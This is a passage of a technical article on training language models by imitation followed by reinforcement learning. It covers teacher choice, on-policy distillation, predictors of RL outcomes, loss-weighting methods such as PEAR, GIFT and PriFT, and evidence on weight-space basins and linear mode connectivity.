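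But the student's reluctance to answer may not have come from GPT-5.5. After imitation, the student answered fewer requests than the teacher did, which Stoianov and colleagues attribute to how they filtered the examples. RL also lasted only 40 steps, so the difference might have disappeared in a longer run. Starting from imitation did lead to more responses that met the customer's need, but the company wanted an agent that could handle more conversations without human help, and it deployed the version trained by RL alone.

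### A teacher can be right and still unhelpful

The customer-support project also shows why correct replies can be bad examples to imitate. The company had thousands of replies written by its human operators. The researchers checked 8,680 factual claims in them against the records available to the agent and could fully verify only 74.8%. Many of the rest were probably true, but the operators had information that the agent didn't have.

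Suppose an operator looks up a customer's account and tells the customer that the bonus will arrive on Friday. An agent that imitates this reply without access to the account learns to promise a date it can't check.

Stoianov and colleagues had a model rewrite the operators' replies without the unsupported claims. An agent trained on the rewritten replies met the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, while the one trained to imitate GPT-5.5 did so in 80.4%. GPT-5.5 had the same tools as the agent, so its examples showed how to find an answer in the available evidence. Removing claims from an operator's reply may have left it accurate but incomplete.

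Extra information can help if the teacher uses it to correct the student's attempts instead of writing answers for the student to copy. In Zeng and colleagues' main method, the student attempted each task and Gemma 4 31B reviewed every action, with access to the correct actions and the grading criteria. For each mistake, Gemma wrote an explanation and a better action, and the student trained on both. The three smaller students then succeeded in 58.9% to 65.3% of the shopping tasks, compared with less than 20% after imitating Gemma's own attempts. After RL on the customer-service tasks, the version of Nemotron trained this way scored about 5 percentage points higher on held-out tasks than the other two versions.

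The reviewer didn't need to be a stronger model. When Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own attempts with the extra information, its success rate rose from 53.1% to 61.0% in the shop and from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service. For the smaller students, removing the reviewer's extra information lowered customer service success by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The quality of the corrections therefore depended partly on the information the reviewer had about the task, not just on its general ability.

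### Learning from a copy that RL has trained

If unfamiliar reasoning is part of the problem, a teacher that resembles the student might work better than a stronger one. Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) tested this in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-Tuning in R1-Style Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to imitate several hundred solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran RL.

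R1 was a good teacher for one task but not the other. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, imitating R1 led to more than 80% accuracy after RL, well above the other starting points. On the MATH problems, imitation lowered accuracy from 23.8% to 18.4%, and RL then progressed slightly more slowly than from the base model.

The researchers next collected correct solutions from a model partly trained with RL and had a new copy of the original base model imitate them, a method they call re-distillation. With 496 solutions to MATH problems, the new copy reached 54.4% without any RL, compared with 56.0% for its teacher. With about 1,000 puzzle solutions, it reached 78.8%, compared with the teacher's 82.0%.

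The researchers also compared how well each teacher's solutions prepared the student for RL, using the same pool of easy puzzles. Starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, the student reached 80.2% accuracy within 25 steps of RL, and the researchers estimate that it learned about five times as fast as it did from R1's solutions. This comparison is close to the test of teacher strength described at the beginning, and the far smaller teacher did better.

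However, the small teacher had itself imitated R1 before its RL run, so it was not independent of R1. Its solutions may have combined R1's methods with changes that suited a small model. As with R1 and R1-Zero, the comparison also leaves out the compute used in the earlier RL run, which in this case lasted 125 steps.

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a quantity they call the sample effect. For a solution a to a problem s, it is

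V(a, s) = g · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here g is the direction in weight space that raises the model's average reward fastest, and the gradient is the direction that makes this solution more probable. V is large when the two directions agree, so that imitating the solution also helps the model with other problems. V depends on the student's weights θ, so a solution can be excellent for one model and nearly useless for another, however clear or correct it is.

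There is a proof that as RL raises a model's reward, the average V of the correct solutions it samples also rises, at least in the first steps. The proof assumes that training and test problems come from the same source and that teacher and student start from the same model. It also relies on a simplified, linear picture of training, so it can't guarantee what happens over a long run.

An experiment with a different student supports the idea. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models by RL on 20 kinds of reasoning task and collected solutions from each. Llama-3.2-3B did worse after imitating Qwen's solutions than after imitating solutions from its own RL-trained copy. On 16 of the tasks, it averaged 47.5% with Qwen's solutions, while the smaller Qwen student averaged 55.4% with the same examples. Differences in ability between the two students may explain part of that gap, but they less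 easily explain why Llama did better with its own copy's solutions.

This makes DeepSeek's decision to take some of R1's first examples from R1-Zero look more sensible, since both models started from the same base.

### Grading the student's own attempts

Even a teacher that resembles the student may not show the student how to recover from its own mistakes. In ordinary imitation, each step in the training examples follows text by the teacher that is correct or at least plausible. When the student later makes an error the teacher would never have made, it has to continue from text unlike the examples, and errors can build up.

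On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher grade text that the student writes. The student produces a rollout, as in RL. The teacher then reads it and calculates how probable it would have made each token at that point. The reward for token yₜ is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

The reward Aₜ is negative if the student gave the token a higher probability than the teacher does. The average of −Aₜ over the student's own rollouts is the reverse KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher.

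Suppose the student is solving the pen problem and writes that £27 is £12 short of £35. It gave "12" a probability of 30%, while the teacher would have given it 1%, so the reward for that token is ln(0.01/0.3), or about −3.4. The student then divides 12 by 2 and answers that there are six notebooks. Given the earlier mistake, the teacher, like the student, gives "six" a very high probability, so the final answer gets almost no penalty. GRPO would have given every token in this rollout the same negative advantage, including the correct calculation of £27.

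Thinking Machines shows the same effect in a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalised the words that led to this approach, but not the wrong final answer.

This more detailed feedback can save a lot of computation. The Qwen3 developers reported that on-policy distillation raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. Thinking Machines ran its own version of the experiment, starting from a Qwen3-8B-Base model that scored 60% after imitating answers to 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company had planned to use Qwen3-32B as the teacher but found that Qwen3-8B, a further-trained version of the student's own base model, worked slightly better.

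In another experiment, Thinking Machines ran RL on Qwen3-8B-Base for 70 steps and then, as in re-distillation, used the RL-trained copy to teach the original model. The student matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than ten steps. This suggests that most of the RL training went into finding a good way to solve the problems, which the model could then learn quickly. The student's step count excludes the teacher's training, and all these figures come from a company that offers a service for this kind of training.

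On-policy distillation shares a limit with RL. If the student never starts the exchange method, the teacher has no attempt at it to grade, so training can't directly make the method more common. Thinking Machines therefore uses ordinary imitation first when the student lacks what it needs.

On-policy distillation also depends more on the teacher being right than imitation followed by RL does. Misra and colleagues could train on nonsense first because their reward later checked every answer. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities are the only reward, so if the teacher is confident in a mistake, the student learns to make it too.

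## How much imitation is enough, and how can a good start be recognised?

After choosing a teacher, developers still have to decide how many examples the student should imitate, how many times it should go through them, and which of the resulting models should go on to RL. They commonly test the candidates after imitation and choose the one with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that companies often assign imitation and RL to separate teams with separate targets, so the imitation team has a strong reason to maximise that score.

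Choosing a starting point by its score before RL works only if models that score higher before RL also tend to score higher after it. The two scores had almost no correlation in the experiment by Misra and colleagues, but that experiment used easy problems and deliberately damaged examples.

### Gains that disappear during RL

Kang and colleagues ran a much larger test with ordinary examples. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, which took more than a million GPU-hours. They varied the number of examples, their length and the number of passes through them, then trained each starting model with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. A single RL run took up to five days. They mainly measured average pass@1 on seven sets of mathematics problems, from school-level word problems to the AIME.

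In one setting, Llama3-8B-Instruct imitated solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, before RL on the MATH problems. The score after imitation explained 43% of the variance in the score after RL (a correlation of about 0.66), so it was an informative but incomplete predictor.

Repeating the examples could raise a model's score before RL without improving its score after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct's score after imitation kept rising for four passes through the same data, but its score after RL rose only for the first two. For Qwen3-4B-Base, more passes led to a lower score after RL, even though imitation had raised the score before RL well above the base model's.

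Some repetition still helped. For the same amount of imitation training, Kang and colleagues usually got better results from two passes through half the examples than from one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

Short solutions had a similar effect to heavy repetition. Models that imitated the shortest solutions improved faster during imitation than models that imitated a random selection, but scored lower after RL. They learned quickly because short solutions resemble what the model already writes. With Qwen3, most sets of examples lowered the final score or left it unchanged. Its best result came from a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest solutions.

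In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Zihan Liu, Zhuolin Yang and colleagues (2025) found the score before RL more informative. Stronger starting models still led to better models after RL with suitable settings, although RL narrowed the gap considerably. The two studies are compatible if it matters why the score rises. Kang and colleagues found that giving Mistral more examples raised its scores both before and after RL, while repeating the same examples kept raising only the score before RL.

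A short trial run of RL doesn't reliably identify a good starting point, because the model that does best early on may not do best in the end. Kang and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* for this warning, and the same thing happened with the screen-navigation agents.

### Held-out loss and many attempts

Kang and colleagues propose two other measurements that developers can make before RL. One is the imitation loss on held-out examples, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that the model has not seen. This loss eventually rises if the model keeps training on the same examples, which suggests that it is memorising them. In these experiments, the score on mathematics problems could keep rising even as the held-out loss rose, but a higher held-out loss was associated with smaller gains during RL.

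The other measurement is pass@64. To estimate it, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each problem and counted the correct ones. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

An extreme example shows why pass@64 could help predict the result of RL. One model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while a second solves every problem 40% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, 50% against 40%, but its pass@64 is also 50%, while the second's is almost 100%. GRPO gets no signal from the first model, because its answers to any given problem are all right or all wrong, but nearly every group of 16 rollouts from the second contains both right and wrong answers.

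The table shows how closely the ranking of the starting models by each measurement matched their ranking by score after RL. A value of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| What varied | Model | Score after imitation | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
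| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no entries for held-out loss because it can't fairly compare models that imitated different kinds of solution. A model trained on short solutions would have a high loss on long ones even if it had memorised nothing.

The researchers also fitted a line to results from some of the starting models and used it to predict the others' final scores. For Mistral with varying amounts of training, the score after imitation explained 29% of the variance in this test, pass@64 explained 57%, and held-out loss explained 79%. A developer could therefore run RL from a few starts and estimate the results for the rest.

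These figures are less reliable than readers might expect from the million GPU-hours used. Each row of the table is based on only 10 to 17 starting models. The analysis excluded Qwen3 because its final scores were so close together, so the predictors were not tested on the model for which imitation helped least. The reported results are also the best from several RL runs and checkpoints, so a start that sometimes fails could look as good as a reliable one.

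Pass@64 can also be high because of lucky guesses. In the arithmetic task by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the models that reached 11% accuracy by guessing would have had a pass@64 above 99.9%, yet RL hardly improved them. Pass@64 is therefore a poor guide on tasks with few possible answers. Lucky guesses matter less on the AIME, where answers range from 0 to 999.

### Stopping too early or too late

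A bad choice of checkpoint can make RL fail altogether, not just lower the final score, as happened in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted Qwen3 models that already reasoned well in text to run Python code in the middle of a solution. When they simply offered the tool, the 30-billion-parameter model almost never called it, and its accuracy on a set of hard competition problems fell from 66.0% to 58.0%.

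The model therefore imitated solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that calls the tool often and writes short pieces of code. Cheng and colleagues describe three stages in what it learned:

- It soon called the tool far more often, but the calls were inefficient or repetitive. Accuracy fell, and more solutions ran out of space.
- With further training, the results of the calls began to contribute to the solution, and both pass@1 and pass@8 rose.
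- Eventually the student picked up incidental features of the teacher's solutions, such as their length, and its performance levelled off or declined.

The researchers started RL from one checkpoint in each stage, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. Training succeeded from the 8-pass checkpoint and collapsed from the other two. Before RL, the 16-pass model had a higher pass@1 than the 8-pass model, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have picked one that failed.

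RL failed after one pass because the model called the tool often but badly, and a reward for the final answer alone gave little guidance on how to call it better. The failure after 16 passes seems to come from a mismatch between two programs used in RL. One generates the rollouts and the other calculates the updates, and they can give the same token slightly different probabilities. The mismatch was about five times larger for the 16-pass model than for the 8-pass model. The researchers suspect that the 16-pass model had overfitted to its teacher and become more likely to produce extremely improbable tokens, which make the updates less stable.

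If so, the 16-pass model may have had a good strategy and failed more because of the RL procedure than because of how it solved problems. The procedure certainly mattered: training also collapsed when the researchers made four updates from each batch of rollouts, and became more stable when they used each batch only once. The comparison also covers just three checkpoints of one model, so eight passes is not a general recommendation. For Mistral, Kang and colleagues found no benefit after two passes.

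Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing a checkpoint by its pass@k and the length of its rollouts. They also found that the mixture of examples matters. When the 4-billion-parameter model imitated only solutions with tool calls, its accuracy without the tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, because it still wrote programs it couldn't run and made up their output. Adding plain-text solutions to the examples brought accuracy back up to 49.0%. After RL, the model scored 58.5% without the tool and 71.3% with it.

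### Giving less weight to steps the student can't continue

Ordinary imitation gives every token in an example the same importance, whether or not the student could follow the solution from there. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this prepares a model badly for RL, in which it will learn from its own rollouts. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the loss for each token by a weight:

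loss = −Σₜ Gₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Gₜ = γ^(T−t) × Δₜ₊₁ × Δₜ₊₂ × … × Δ_T

Here T is the length of the example, and Δⱼ is the student's probability for token j divided by the teacher's. The factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. A token's weight therefore depends on how likely the student is, compared with the teacher, to write everything that comes after it.

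Suppose the teacher's solution to the pen problem starts with "Pretend" and only two later tokens matter. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.4. If we ignore γ, the weight for "Pretend" is (0.3 × 0.4)/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.17. The two later tokens have weights of 0.5 and 1. The student therefore learns mostly how to continue the exchange method and less about how to start it. As it gets better at continuing, the weight for "Pretend" rises. Without these weights, the student might learn to start the exchange method before it could finish it, and waste many of its rollouts in RL.

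Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio so that no single token can lower the weight of earlier tokens by more than about 8% or raise it by more than about 35%. A token loses most of its weight only if the student assigns low probability to many of the later tokens.

The researchers collected about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles from Qwen3-8B and trained base models of the same size or smaller to imitate them. They then ran the same GRPO training on puzzles from a different collection, Enigmata. The table shows the percentage solved after RL.

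| Student | RL alone | Ordinary imitation, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Imitation was useful here, and PEAR's weights made it more useful. On mathematics, PEAR raised average pass@1 after RL by 4 to 6 percentage points for three of the four students. The fourth, a small model that had already imitated DeepSeek-R1, gained 25 points. But after ordinary imitation and RL, this model got only 1% of its attempts at 2024 AIME problems right, so PEAR may have helped mainly by preventing damage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gain to the unusually big difference between this student and its teacher.

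A control experiment supports the idea that the continuation matters. It weighted each token only by the student's probability for that token divided by the teacher's. After RL on mathematics, this weighting did worse than ordinary imitation for three of four model sizes, while PEAR did better for all four.

This method is in some tension with the priming experiments. Llama benefited from imitating backtracking because it rarely backtracked on its own, but PEAR gives less weight to steps that lead into unfamiliar text. A strong version of PEAR might teach a student to refine its existing strategies instead of learning a useful new one. Students trained with PEAR still improved on Enigmata, but Zhang and colleagues measured success rather than which strategies the students used.

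In their experiments, neither pass@1 nor pass@k before RL reliably predicted how 19 models trained with different imitation losses would rank after it. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss that ignored every token to which the student gave a low probability led to the best score before RL and the worst afterwards. Pass@64 may work well for comparing amounts or kinds of examples, as in the study by Kang and colleagues, but less well for comparing different ways of imitating them.

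### Keeping other options open

PEAR still tries to give the example's next token as much probability as possible. An alternative is to change the target itself. In ordinary imitation, the target is 100% for the example's token and 0% for every other token. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, replace this with a target that starts from the base model's own probabilities:

target(y) = π_base(y) × e^κ / Z if y is the example's token

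target(y) = π_base(y) / Z for every other token

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and κ sets how strongly the student should follow the example. (The paper writes κ as β, the letter used earlier for the KL penalty.) If the base model gives "Pretend" a probability of 2%, the target is 75% with κ = 5 and 99.8% with κ = 10. The other tokens share the rest in their original proportions. As κ grows, the target approaches that of ordinary imitation.

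The formula has the same form as the one for the best model under a KL penalty, with a "reward" for matching the example. Physicists use the same kind of formula for systems at a given temperature. Here 1/κ corresponds to the temperature, so the paper describes ordinary imitation as the zero-temperature limit. Imitation multiplies the odds by e^κ, and RL can still multiply them further. But the derivation has RL continue to reward the example's own tokens, whereas real RL rewards any solution with the right answer, including one that uses a different method.

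Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO on 10,000 other problems. After RL, Qwen averaged 59.55% across six sets of mathematics and programming problems when it started from GIFT and 55.06% when it started from ordinary imitation. Llama averaged 39.07% and 34.12%, respectively.

Before RL, Qwen had a slightly lower pass@1 on the mathematics problems with GIFT than with ordinary imitation (46.1% against 46.6%), but a higher pass@8 (63.2% against 58.0%). This would be expected if RL benefits from more varied attempts. Llama fits this explanation less well. Its pass@8 was 44.9% with GIFT and 44.3% with ordinary imitation, yet the difference after RL was almost 5 points.

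The choice of κ also raises doubts about why GIFT worked. For Qwen, κ was 20. If the base model gives the example's token a probability of 2%, GIFT's target then gives all the alternatives together about one in ten million, so it is almost the same as the target in ordinary imitation. The two targets differ substantially only when the base model gives the example's token a probability below roughly one in a hundred million. GIFT may therefore have helped Qwen by not forcing it to learn a few extremely improbable tokens, rather than by keeping many reasonable alternatives available.

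The comparison may also overstate GIFT's advantage. The models went through the examples six times, and RL after ordinary imitation barely changed Qwen's average, which was 55.22% without RL and 55.06% with it. Fewer passes of ordinary imitation might have produced a better starting point for RL. The researchers also chose κ partly based on mathematics benchmark results after RL.

### Doubt where there are few examples

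GIFT takes its alternatives from the base model. Wagenmaker and colleagues, whose proof about lost actions came up earlier, take theirs from uncertainty about the teacher. If a student has seen the teacher in some situation only a few times, the teacher might well do something there that the student has not yet seen. They measure how well the student allows for this with a number γ, unrelated to the γ in PEAR. A policy π covers the demonstrator π_demo if, in every situation s and for every action a,

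π(a | s) ≥ γ × π_demo(a | s)

With γ = 0.1, the student needs at most about ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try any particular action. γ can be 0 with plain imitation, so the student may never try some of the actions the demonstrator takes.

Their method, posterior behavioural cloning, adds one imaginary observation of every possible action. If the data contain N(s) observations of a situation, N(s, a) of which show action a, and there are A possible actions, the adjusted probability is

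(N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + A)

Suppose a robot has four possible movements, and in six demonstrations the human moved left five times and right once. Plain imitation gives probabilities of 83%, 17%, 0% and 0%. The adjusted probabilities are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. With 600 demonstrations in the same proportions, each unseen movement would get less than 0.2%, so the robot explores most where it has the fewest demonstrations.

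The final policy mixes a small amount of these adjusted probabilities with plain imitation. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, before RL, this policy has the same performance guarantee as plain imitation, up to a constant factor. To try actions the demonstrator takes fairly rarely, the robot needs roughly A + H times as many attempts as the demonstrator, where H is the number of steps in the task. Adding the same random noise everywhere is much less efficient. The noise also disturbs the robot in situations it already handles well, so it must be very weak to avoid harming performance.

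Real robots rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so the researchers couldn't count the actions taken in each situation. Instead, they trained several networks on different random samples of the demonstrations and measured how much the networks' predictions disagreed. They then trained the robot's policy on the demonstrated actions, adding more noise to those actions where the networks disagreed more.

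In simulation, each robot made 1,000 attempts. A second network learned to predict which actions would lead to success, and the robot then chose the most promising of several sampled actions. This improves behaviour without changing the original policy.

| Task | Plain imitation | Same noise everywhere | Posterior behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Can | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
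| Square | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 |

The new method beat plain imitation on all three tasks, but uniform noise did slightly better on one of them. The researchers also report gains with RL methods that do update the policy.

The counting formula wouldn't work for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a single example of how to continue a sentence, it would give the observed token a probability of 0.002% and spread nearly all the rest over tokens that make no sense there. A better method would give more probability to the plausible unseen tokens. The model's own probabilities before imitation are an obvious way to estimate which tokens are plausible, and GIFT uses them.

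### Which model should set the weights?

PEAR weights the examples using the student's current probabilities, which change throughout imitation. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *PriFT* that such changes can reinforce themselves. If a method gives more weight to tokens that already have a high probability under the student, training makes those tokens even more likely, which increases their weight again. In an experiment with medical questions, tokens that started with a high probability soon approached 100%, while the least likely ones fell towards zero.

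Their simplest remedy is to take the weights from a frozen copy of the model, π_pt, saved before imitation began:

loss = −Σₜ π_pt(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

If the frozen copy gives "Pretend" a probability of 2%, the token keeps a weight of 0.02 however much the student changes. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the frozen copy's probabilities instead of the current student's raised pass@16 before RL by 14.76 points. The student learned noticeably less well when Wang and colleagues trained the copy before freezing it, even on as few as 2,000 examples.

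After RL, models that started from PriFT reportedly scored up to 9.57 points higher than models that started from other imitation methods, with scores averaged over 16 attempts per problem. That is the best case, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

Training on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability can work less well than training on unlikely ones. In one medical experiment, LLaMA-2-7B scored 33.4% after ordinary imitation. Training only on the half of the tokens that were most likely under the frozen copy lowered the score to 30.6%, while training only on the least likely half raised it to 35.7%. The unlikely tokens may contain the medical facts that the model needs to learn. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also developed a version of PriFT that relies less on raw probabilities.

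PriFT and PEAR use different criteria for whether a token is worth learning. PriFT uses how likely the model found the token itself, whereas PEAR uses whether the student could continue from it. The control experiment with PEAR suggests that a token's own probability is not enough, but the weights in that experiment came from the current student and also depended on the teacher's probabilities. A fair comparison would use the same students, examples and RL for both methods and include a frozen version of PEAR.

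### Bugs in the baselines

A new method can also look good because the method it was compared with was not working properly. In April 2026, researchers reported that software bugs had weakened the imitation baselines in published work on "mixed" methods, which combine learning from examples with RL instead of finishing one before starting the other. After they fixed the bugs, plain imitation followed by RL averaged 57.0, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method.

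The correction most directly undermines the claim that mixing imitation and RL is better than doing them in sequence. In their own comparison, Zhao and colleagues had found that two mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, scored 56.7% and 56.3%, ahead of 55.1% for ordinary imitation followed by RL. That lead of less than two points is weak evidence, because a bug in the baseline can hide a deficit of almost four points.

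The correction also weakens the broader argument that ordinary imitation leaves a model unable to explore, to the extent that this argument relies on the faulty baselines. GIFT's average lead over ordinary imitation was between 4 and 5 points, and PEAR's lead in mathematics was similar for most students. Gains of this size need repeating against a carefully checked baseline, although the correction doesn't show that either comparison contained a bug.

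Comparisons between models trained with the same imitation code are more reliable. An error that affected every start equally would not easily explain why extra passes over the imitation data raised Mistral's score before RL but not after it in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. It also would not easily explain why PEAR's weights worked better when they took the rest of the solution into account.

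## Is there a basin in the weights?

Taken literally, the claim is that the first phase of training puts the weights in a basin and they stay there throughout the second. Most of the experiments so far measured scores or labelled strategies, neither of which shows where a model lies in weight space. Researchers have tested the literal claim mainly on networks that classify images or sentences.

### An early version of the claim

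In the 2000s, networks with many layers were hard to train from random weights. One remedy was to first train the layers one at a time on unlabelled data, for example by having each layer reconstruct its input from a copy with some values deleted. After this unsupervised pre-training, the whole network learned from labelled examples, such as images of handwritten digits.

In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues argued that pre-training puts the weights in a favourable basin of attraction, a region from which further training leads to the same minimum of the loss. A small change early in training can move a network into a neighbouring basin, but this becomes unlikely as the weights grow. They concluded that pre-training and the earliest examples lead a network into "a basin from which supervised training does not escape".

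They first ruled out a simpler explanation, that pre-training only gives the weights a more suitable size, by drawing random starting weights with the same spread of values as the pre-trained ones. Networks with two hidden layers then misclassified 1.69% of the digits, compared with 1.77% from ordinary random weights and 1.37% after pre-training. So the benefit came mostly from how the weights were set relative to one another.

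They also followed 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without. At each stage of training, they joined each network's outputs on all the test images into one long list of numbers, then mapped these lists onto a plane. The two groups started in different regions and stayed there. The pre-trained networks became more alike as training went on, while the others became less alike.

This is good evidence that the starting point affected how the networks finally behaved, but only indirect evidence about their weights. Erhan and colleagues avoided comparing weights because reordering a network's units changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes. The pre-trained networks also diverged from one another after about seven passes through the data, apparently towards different minima. Pre-training therefore seems to have led the networks to a small region with many basins rather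 than a single basin.

To test the influence of early examples, the researchers trained networks on 10 million images and varied one million of them at a time. Varying the earliest images changed the final outputs more than varying later ones, except for the last images, which had a strong influence because they were the most recent. Pre-training made the outputs less sensitive to such changes.

These results do not fit well with the idea of a deeper valley. On the standard set of 60,000 digits, the larger pre-trained networks usually had a higher loss on the training images than networks without pre-training, but a lower loss on new ones. With 10 million images, pre-training lowered the training error too. Erhan and colleagues note that other data might lead to different conclusions. Their second training phase was supervised, so unlike RL, it did not depend on what the network sampled.

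### Following a straight line between two models

A more direct test, known as linear mode connectivity, is the blending check described at the beginning: two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low on the straight line between them. For models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the height of any barrier is

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)) ]

Here L is the loss and α, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the first model in the blend. Suppose the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44. If the loss changed evenly along the line, an equal blend would have a loss of 0.42. If the blend's actual loss is 0.90, the barrier is at least 0.48, but if it is 0.41, there is no barrier at that point.

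A barrier can exist even between models that do exactly the same thing. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and should return the input unchanged. For an input of 1, its squared error is (uv − 1)². The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies the input by about 1.56 and has a loss of about 0.32. A curved path that keeps uv equal to 1 avoids this barrier. Reordering the units of a larger network can create the same kind of barrier, so careful researchers try to match up the units of the two networks before testing for one.

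*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) traces linear connectivity to work from 2019 and 2020, in which researchers found straight, low-loss paths between models that shared a short period of training and then trained separately. This suggests that a brief shared phase can be enough to put later runs in the same basin.

### When fine-tuned models share a basin

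In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started with networks trained to classify ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned these networks, or trained them further on a narrower task, using chest X-rays, clip art, quick drawings or another set of photographs. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same tasks from random weights.

Pairs of fine-tuned networks generally had no barrier between them, and some blends did slightly better than either network. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both runs began from the same random weights. So whether a barrier appears depends both on sharing a starting point and on how much the network has already learned by then.

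The fine-tuned networks were also closer together. The table gives the straight-line distance between the weights of two networks trained on the same task.

| Images | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |

Distance only roughly predicts whether two networks have a barrier between them. The two X-ray networks trained from random weights had one, though they were only slightly further apart than the fine-tuned ones.

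Behaviour matched the weights in these experiments. Two fine-tuned networks made mistakes that were more alike than those of a fine-tuned network and one trained from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that a network's score before fine-tuning could be a misleading guide to how good a starting point it was. Its accuracy on the original photographs jumped when they lowered the learning rate, but versions saved just before and after the jump were about equally good starting points. Kang and colleagues later found a similar mismatch between scores before and after RL.

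### Separate basins for separate shortcuts

Language models do not always follow this pattern. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the random weights of a new output layer.

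"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog", but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks whether the sentences share words would accept both inferences. This shortcut often works on ordinary examples, so the researchers also used HANS, a test set designed to expose such shortcuts.

The copies formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and high ones between them.

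| Cluster | Copies | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy when shared words are misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4 | 30.1 |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9 | 9.6 |

The two clusters had almost the same ordinary scores, but the smaller one relied much more on the shortcut. Neither had really learned to avoid it, since guessing would give 50% on the misleading examples. The larger cluster was also more prone to a different error, accepting any second sentence that appeared as a grammatical unit within the first. Juneja and colleagues therefore interpret the clusters as two strategies, one that uses sentence structure and one that treats a sentence as an unordered set of words.

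They repeated the test with 100 copies trained to recognise duplicate questions and measured barriers at three points during training. Copies near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes moved towards the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it. This resembles what the common account predicts for RL. But the difference in behaviour was small. On questions with rearranged words, the clusters had average F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.436 and 0.424.

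The clusters also depended on the starting model and the training procedure. They were no longer clear in RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer. Training BERT's new output layer alone before the rest of the network greatly reduced the barriers, so even a small preliminary phase can change which basins later training reaches. The evidence that basins match strategies is still correlational, and simple distance between the weights predicted the use of shortcuts well too.

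### Removing a habit that never comes up

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately created models with different strategies. They added a small box to photographs of objects such as planes and cats, and the position of the box indicated the correct label. A network could therefore label a photograph by recognising the object or by locating the box. The researchers could tell which strategy a network used by moving the box or swapping the object.

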